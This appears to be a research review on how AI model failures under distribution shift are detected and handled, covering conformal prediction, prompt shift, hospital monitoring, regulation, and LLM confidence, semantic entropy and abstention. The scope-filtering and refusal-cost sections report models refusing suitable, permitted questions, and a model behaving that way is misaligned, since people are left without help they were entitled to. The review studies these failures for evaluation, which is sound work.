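Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, examined how well conformal prediction worked on supply-chain records during the pandemic. In each of eight tasks, a model had to fill in one detail of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on part of the data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later orders. The target coverage was 90%. The last column of the table shows the most important input variable's share of the total importance of all inputs.

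| Detail to predict | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage afterwards | Share of top variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms of an item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 28.9% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms of an order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 23.7% |
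| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 42.6% |

MMD, the classifier test and the PSI detected a shift in all eight tasks. For the PSI, this is partly because Lee used a threshold of 0.002 instead of the usual 0.1. More importantly, the correlation between the size of the measured shift and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19, a result that does not depend on any threshold. With only eight tasks, the true correlation could be considerably higher, but there is good reason to expect a weak one. Five of the tasks had the same number of records and apparently concerned the same orders. A test that uses only inputs can hardly distinguish between these tasks, yet their losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points.

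The models for shipping conditions and sales group relied most on the sale's document number, and almost none of the numbers in the training data occurred again later. Relying on this number resembles a shortcut, because it has no lasting connection with how a company ships its goods. In the tasks that failed badly, the models became more confident as they became less accurate, and the prediction sets shrank. A monitor designed to detect falling confidence could have missed the drop in accuracy.

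Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 18.9 percentage points for shipping conditions and 15.5 for payment terms, but only from 0.0% to 2.2% for the sales group. These figures come from a single training run, and none of the gains was statistically significant after a correction for testing three tasks. Lee also tried a method that adjusts the threshold as right answers arrive. It restored much of the lost coverage, but the sets for the sales group grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, making them almost useless.

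Lee proposes checking before deployment how heavily a model relies on its top variable. Across 16 tasks, including eight from other fields, this reliance, measured as a share, had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. The proposed warning level of 40% would have raised a false alarm about the sales office. The correlation was also much weaker for neural networks, at 0.43 on the original eight tasks.

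### Shifts in what users ask a language model

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured shift in WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used MAUVE, which compares numerical representations of two sets of texts and can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Its value is close to 1 for similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones.

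To measure the effect on performance, they fine-tuned three general models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on requests from different periods, user groups and places. They compared each fine-tuned model with a reference model built from the same base but trained on requests that matched the test in period, user group or place. They used GPT-4o to judge which answer was better.

| Difference between training and test requests | MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the reference model | Comparisons won |
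|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Randomly chosen sets of requests had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so all three differences were real. Seegmiller and Preum summarise the effect as an average loss of 73%, meaning the share of comparisons that the models lost. This figure does not measure the fall in accuracy, because a model can lose many comparisons by a small margin.

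As the time between training and use grew, MAUVE fell and the models lost more often. But across the three kinds of difference, MAUVE predicted harm poorly. Requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often in the tests of user groups. The design of the tests may explain part of this. In the tests over time, the reference model's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar material. In the tests of user groups, they had learned from entirely different users. Frequent users often reused the same template, so a reference model could have trained on requests almost identical to those in the test. Language may also have contributed to the differences between places, since the sample request from Paris is in French although the researchers had meant to include only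 English.

### Testing on local cases

Monitors that work without labels depend on assumptions about the shift. A test on labelled local cases avoids these assumptions but can require many cases. If a model finds 90 of 100 ill patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital would have to label about 5,000 patients to find those 100.

Before adoption, a hospital can run the model silently and compare its outputs with later diagnoses, or use local records to adapt it, as four health systems did with Epic's sepsis model. After adoption, staff can regularly label a small random sample. The sample has to include cases that triggered no alarm so that staff can estimate how many errors the monitor missed. Regular labelling also detects changes in the right answers, if the labellers know the current rules.

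Many hospitals seem to lack this information. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk (ECRI, 2026). Of these, 31% said they had seen an AI output in the previous year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. The survey is small and cannot give an error rate, but the share of unsure answers suggests that many organisations do not check systematically.

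### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly made recommendations. Its non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after a product reaches the market, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The FDA later put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance.

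The FDA has also made it easier to update a model. In 2025 it issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, such a plan includes performance requirements and lets a manufacturer make certain changes without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. This could speed up retraining after a shift, but a retrained model may behave differently at a hospital that had tested the old one.

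In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. One option is to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would be risky if the monitoring mainly tested inputs, because such tests can miss harmful changes. The FDA's discussion paper also considers tests on real patient data and silent use before adoption, but it does not commit the agency to any approach, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

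The FDA is also paying for better evidence. Under a contract announced on 3 December 2026, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data on AI devices in US hospitals and publish the results on dashboards (ECRI, 2026). The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. A smaller FDA-funded project in Maryland will use public datasets and nearly 6,000 local patient records to test software that looks for blood clots in the lungs (Holland, 2026, *UMD Computer Scientists Receive 2 Federal Awards*).

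The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the main obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear, because Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, lists it as in force since 2 August 2026.

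The amendments also changed what providers have to prepare. The European Commission's original proposal, published by the Council of the EU, dropped the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan to give companies more flexibility. The Commission must now publish guidance on these plans instead, as a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) shows. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, other units of the same type and model can have a grace period before the new rules apply.

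## Language models that ask, refuse or hand over outside their scope

A hospital can compare a new tissue slide with the slides its classifier learned from, but users of a language model can rarely compare a question with the training data, because developers disclose little about the vast collections of text they use. The models also accept any text as input. A question about a county court's filing rules looks much like one about the US Supreme Court's, and the model will answer both fluently.

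*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains why models still write confidently about rare subjects. Training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, and a fact that seldom appears in the training data has little influence on the result. A typical continuation can therefore score better in training than the correct one. This affects local statutes, lower-court procedure and rare diseases. In one study reviewed in the paper, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs.

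A warning therefore has to come from the model's own output, or from a separate check of the question or the answer.

### Stated confidence

The simplest check is to prompt the model for a confidence score with each answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 82.8% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 80.9%. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly with a confidence of 90.9%, and Mistral 7B answered half correctly with a confidence of 98.7%.

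The researchers then added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed. They interpret this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the questions were still complete and accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model had little reason to become less confident.

In their other, more informative experiment, they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and the five models chose the new option in only 16% to 38% of cases. The table shows four of the models.

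| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | over 99% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |

The wording of the new option probably makes the models look worse than they are. The question still contained enough information to work out the answer, but the right option was missing, so a model that had worked it out had no accurate option to choose. GPT-5 rarely abstained, but its confidence fell. If a clinic sent every answer with a confidence of 80% or less to a doctor, the doctor would see about 75% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 30% of GPT-4o's. The doctor would probably also see many right answers, because GPT-5's average confidence on the ordinary questions was only 81%.

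Training can improve a model's stated confidence, but not always on the hardest questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested calibration methods on two small models that answer questions about medical images. On the hardest questions, which require several steps of clinical reasoning, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Models also favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that they were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was almost zero when the answer was attributed to the user and up to 60% when it was attributed to the model. A developer could reduce this bias by telling the model that someone else wrote the draft it is checking, but this might not reveal which drafts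 are wrong, because confidence differed little between right and wrong answers.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to put the same question to a model several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues made this method, called semantic entropy, widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The software samples several answers with some randomness, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

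H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all groups

where p is each group's share of the answers. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a landlord's notice period ten times. Seven answers give 30 days in various wordings, two give 60 days and one gives 90. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared semantic entropy with stated confidence and measures based on word probabilities, testing ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy was the best method overall, but its quality varied widely between specialties. In a separate test of GPT-4.1, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.50 in speech-language pathology, which is no better than guessing. A hospital that validated the method in one department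 could not rely on it in another.

The result for speech-language pathology may be due to the models knowing very little about the field or to many mistakes in the answer key. Every model answered only 27% to 35% of those questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the larger ones did well in the other specialties. The test grouped answers by the multiple-choice option they selected, which is easier than grouping free text by meaning.

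Medical fine-tuning did not consistently improve the uncertainty estimates. Testoni and Calixto found that biomedical models often seemed overconfident, like the medical model in the jargon study. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the smallest general model, with 3 billion parameters, had the best AUROC but answered only about 51% of the questions correctly, so a model's uncertainty estimates can be useful even when many of its answers are wrong.

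Low entropy shows only that a model's answers are consistent. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. This is a serious weakness for detecting contextual errors, because a chatbot that has learned a repealed rule, or assumes the wrong state, may repeat the same answer ten times. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement to match accuracy, but mainly for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Most products use models that have had this training.

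If ten long answers all differ in some detail, each forms its own group, and the entropy is 2.30 whether the differences are trivial or dangerous. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found that newer models tend to write longer answers, which makes this problem more common.

The original method grouped two answers together if a language model judged that each implied the other. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) instead groups answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, with little loss of performance. This could be risky in law, because "the landlord may" and "the landlord may not" can have similar representations.

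Testoni and Calixto also tried to avoid repeated sampling by using the length of a model's written reasoning, the number of questions in it and the number of times it contained the word "Wait". These features worked nearly as well as semantic entropy for two reasoning models. But "Wait" was associated with wrong answers in one model and right answers in the other, so developers would have to fit the method to each model.

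### When the right legal authority is missing

A lawyer checking a citation needs to know whether any of the available cases supports the point. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

Demir tested whether models notice when the right holding, or legal ruling, is missing from a list of options. Each of the 5,314 test passages came from a US court opinion and cited a case, and the model had to choose the holding for which the court had cited that case. Demir added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 passages, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

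Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these 1,670 passages. In one example all six picked the same wrong holding, so a lawyer who compared their answers would have found no disagreement. Demir used relatively cheap models at low reasoning settings, and stronger ones may do better.

The study also included decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the passages where none was right. But it also abstained on 26.2% of those where the right holding was listed, compared with fewer than 8% for every generative model. When the best generative model's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed, its wrong citations fell by half, but more passages had to be sent to a person.

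In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain from medical exam questions because facts are missing or because the question offers the option. They used GPT-4.1-mini to delete essential details from the questions, then tested models on the original and shortened versions, with and without an option to abstain. Adding the option increased the models' measured uncertainty far more than deleting the facts did. Part of this may be an effect of the uncertainty measure, the size of conformal prediction sets, because an extra option is one more label that a set can contain. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Developers should offer a way to abstain, but they cannot assume that a model will use it mainly when information is missing.

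### Deciding whether a question is in scope

A specialist product can also restrict the questions it accepts, most simply by describing its job in the prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this by giving each of 20 open models 21 jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, with lists of allowed and forbidden tasks. They asked 50 suitable questions per job and 3,351 exam questions unrelated to any of the jobs.

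| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |

Mistral refused almost every off-topic question, but also more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. Qwen did well at both refusing off-topic questions and answering the rest. All the models were much less reliable when an off-topic question resembled the assistant's normal work. Models refused more off-topic questions when prompts directed them back to their assigned job or to the core of the question.

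A separate classifier can check the question before the main model receives it. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a service for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A short call to a language model first filters out off-topic messages. If the question passes but the search finds no adequate document, the answering model has instructions to acknowledge this and direct the user to the support team. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) treats a question as out of scope if it cannot be answered from the system's document library.

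Filters that check only a question's subject do not prevent contextual errors. For example, if a tenant from a neighbouring state asks a tenancy chatbot about notice periods, the question is on topic, and the chatbot's library may contain a passage that seems to answer it but applies to the wrong state.

### Reward models for legal answers

Developers can also check an answer against the documents after the model has written it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained to do this. A reward model scores answers, and developers can use the scores to train a chatbot or choose between drafts. These reward models learned to give higher scores to answers that the supplied passages support, and to score a refusal above an answer when the passages are insufficient.

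The legal training data came from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, the researchers assembled sets of ten passages, and only some sets included the passage that contained the answer. Four language models wrote answers, another model labelled them, and the researchers paired better answers with worse ones.

When the passages were insufficient, refusals averaged about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) and attempted answers about 104, so a reward model could learn to judge answers by length rather than quality. The researchers therefore rewrote answers to make the lengths more similar. After training on these pairs and on general ones, Ministral-8B preferred the better answer in 84.9% of legal test pairs, up from 59.3%. Training on the general pairs alone raised its score to 67.6%, which suggests that some skill in checking answers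 against sources carries over to law.

The researchers then tested three models on US law. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong conclusion, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Housing statutes, before | Housing statutes, after | Bar exam, before | Bar exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2% | 70.4% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 60.7% | 61.5% |

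Ministral gained a substantial 16.2 points on housing statutes, but the two Qwen models gained less than 3. Before training, Ministral preferred "yes" for almost every housing question. Afterwards it was right on 61% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 74% of those whose answer was "no", so it had become better at distinguishing the two. Its gain of 4.3 points on the bar exam is five of 117 questions and could be due to chance.

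Franzone and colleagues describe the training data as primarily Victorian, but only 940 of the 2,540 pairs concerned Victorian law, and the other 1,600 were general. More importantly, the US tests always included a right conclusion and never required a refusal. They therefore provide some evidence that the ability to judge whether a text supports a conclusion can transfer to another country's law, but they do not test whether the ability to recognise insufficient evidence also transfers.

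The ability to compare an answer with a passage probably transfers more easily than the ability to recognize one's limits, because it mostly requires careful reading. Noticing that the passage comes from a repealed statute requires knowledge of the local law, and a reward model that treats its sources as correct would give a high score to an answer based on that passage. The study also did not test whether a chatbot trained with these reward models would give better answers or refuse more appropriately.

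### Adapting to context or asking for it

Li and colleagues propose context switching as a remedy for contextual errors, meaning that a model adapts to the specialty, place and patient at the time of use. In their example of the patient with neurological and pulmonary symptoms, a supervising agent could use specialised agents for both fields and look for a single disease. If no tissue slide were available, the model could rely on laboratory results and notes instead.

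How a model should apply a guideline depends partly on where the patient lives. The World Health Organization recommends the drug isoniazid to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV where tuberculosis is common, but doctors disagree about when to start it, partly because tuberculosis risk varies by region. For the patient who cannot reach a cancer clinic, the system could monitor symptoms at home through a chatbot linked to the care team. Li and colleagues suggest measuring success by adherence to local guidelines, successful referrals and kept appointments.

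Their article contains no experiments, and nobody has shown that one system can do all this, but other studies have tested parts of the idea. In CrossLex, models were almost always right when a question named one jurisdiction, so they can often use context they are given. They are less reliable at noticing when context is missing. In CARE-Bench, models asked for more information in only a third of the cases that required it. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Johri and colleagues in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or manage incomplete information.

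*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) uses court cases about unauthorised legal practice to create test conversations with popular chatbots. The attorneys in this study pointed to chatbots that failed to ask for essential facts while inviting users to rely on their advice, whereas most evaluations of legal AI look for invented citations.

Asking the user for missing context is simpler than context switching, and in some fields a developer can require it. A tenancy chatbot could require the user's state and the date of the lease before answering. Many more facts might matter in medicine, so a system could instead draft an answer for each plausible context and ask only if the drafts differ. This might catch errors that semantic entropy misses, because repeating a question does not change which state the model assumes the user lives in. It would still depend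 on the user's reply, and Bean and colleagues found that users often leave out important details.

### The cost of refusing

A refusal prevents an error only if the answer would have been wrong. UpToDate declined 19% of the hospital queries in the NYU study, but it might have answered some of them well. In the study by Franzone and colleagues, the four models that wrote answers refused 19% to 30% of questions even when they had the right passage. They correctly refused 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only about 74% of the time when a search had found passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer.

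Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are and how much a wrong answer costs. When no holding was right, Jev made 7.7 percentage points fewer wrong picks than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious generative model in Demir's test. When one was right, it abstained at least 18 points more often. Let u be the share of questions with no right option, and k the cost of a wrong citation divided by the cost of a needless abstention. Jev's caution pays off if

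7.7 × u × k > 18 × (1 − u)

In Demir's test, the right holding was missing from the options in 31% of questions (u), so a wrong citation would have to be at least five times as harmful as a needless abstention for Jev's abstentions to be worthwhile. If u were only 5%, it would have to be at least 44 times as harmful. Both figures would be lower if Jev's abstentions also prevented some wrong picks when the right holding was listed, which they may have done but which this calculation leaves out.

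Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research. If a needless abstention wastes five minutes of a lawyer's time, 44 of them waste less than four hours. A false citation that reaches a court can easily do more harm than that, as it did in *Farris*, but one the lawyer catches while checking the draft does much less.

The harm a refusal does also depends on where the user can turn instead. A lawyer can search a database, but a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may turn to a worse source. A chatbot can avoid some refusals by asking for a missing fact. Once the tenant has named the state, the chatbot needs to refuse only if its library does not cover that state's law.
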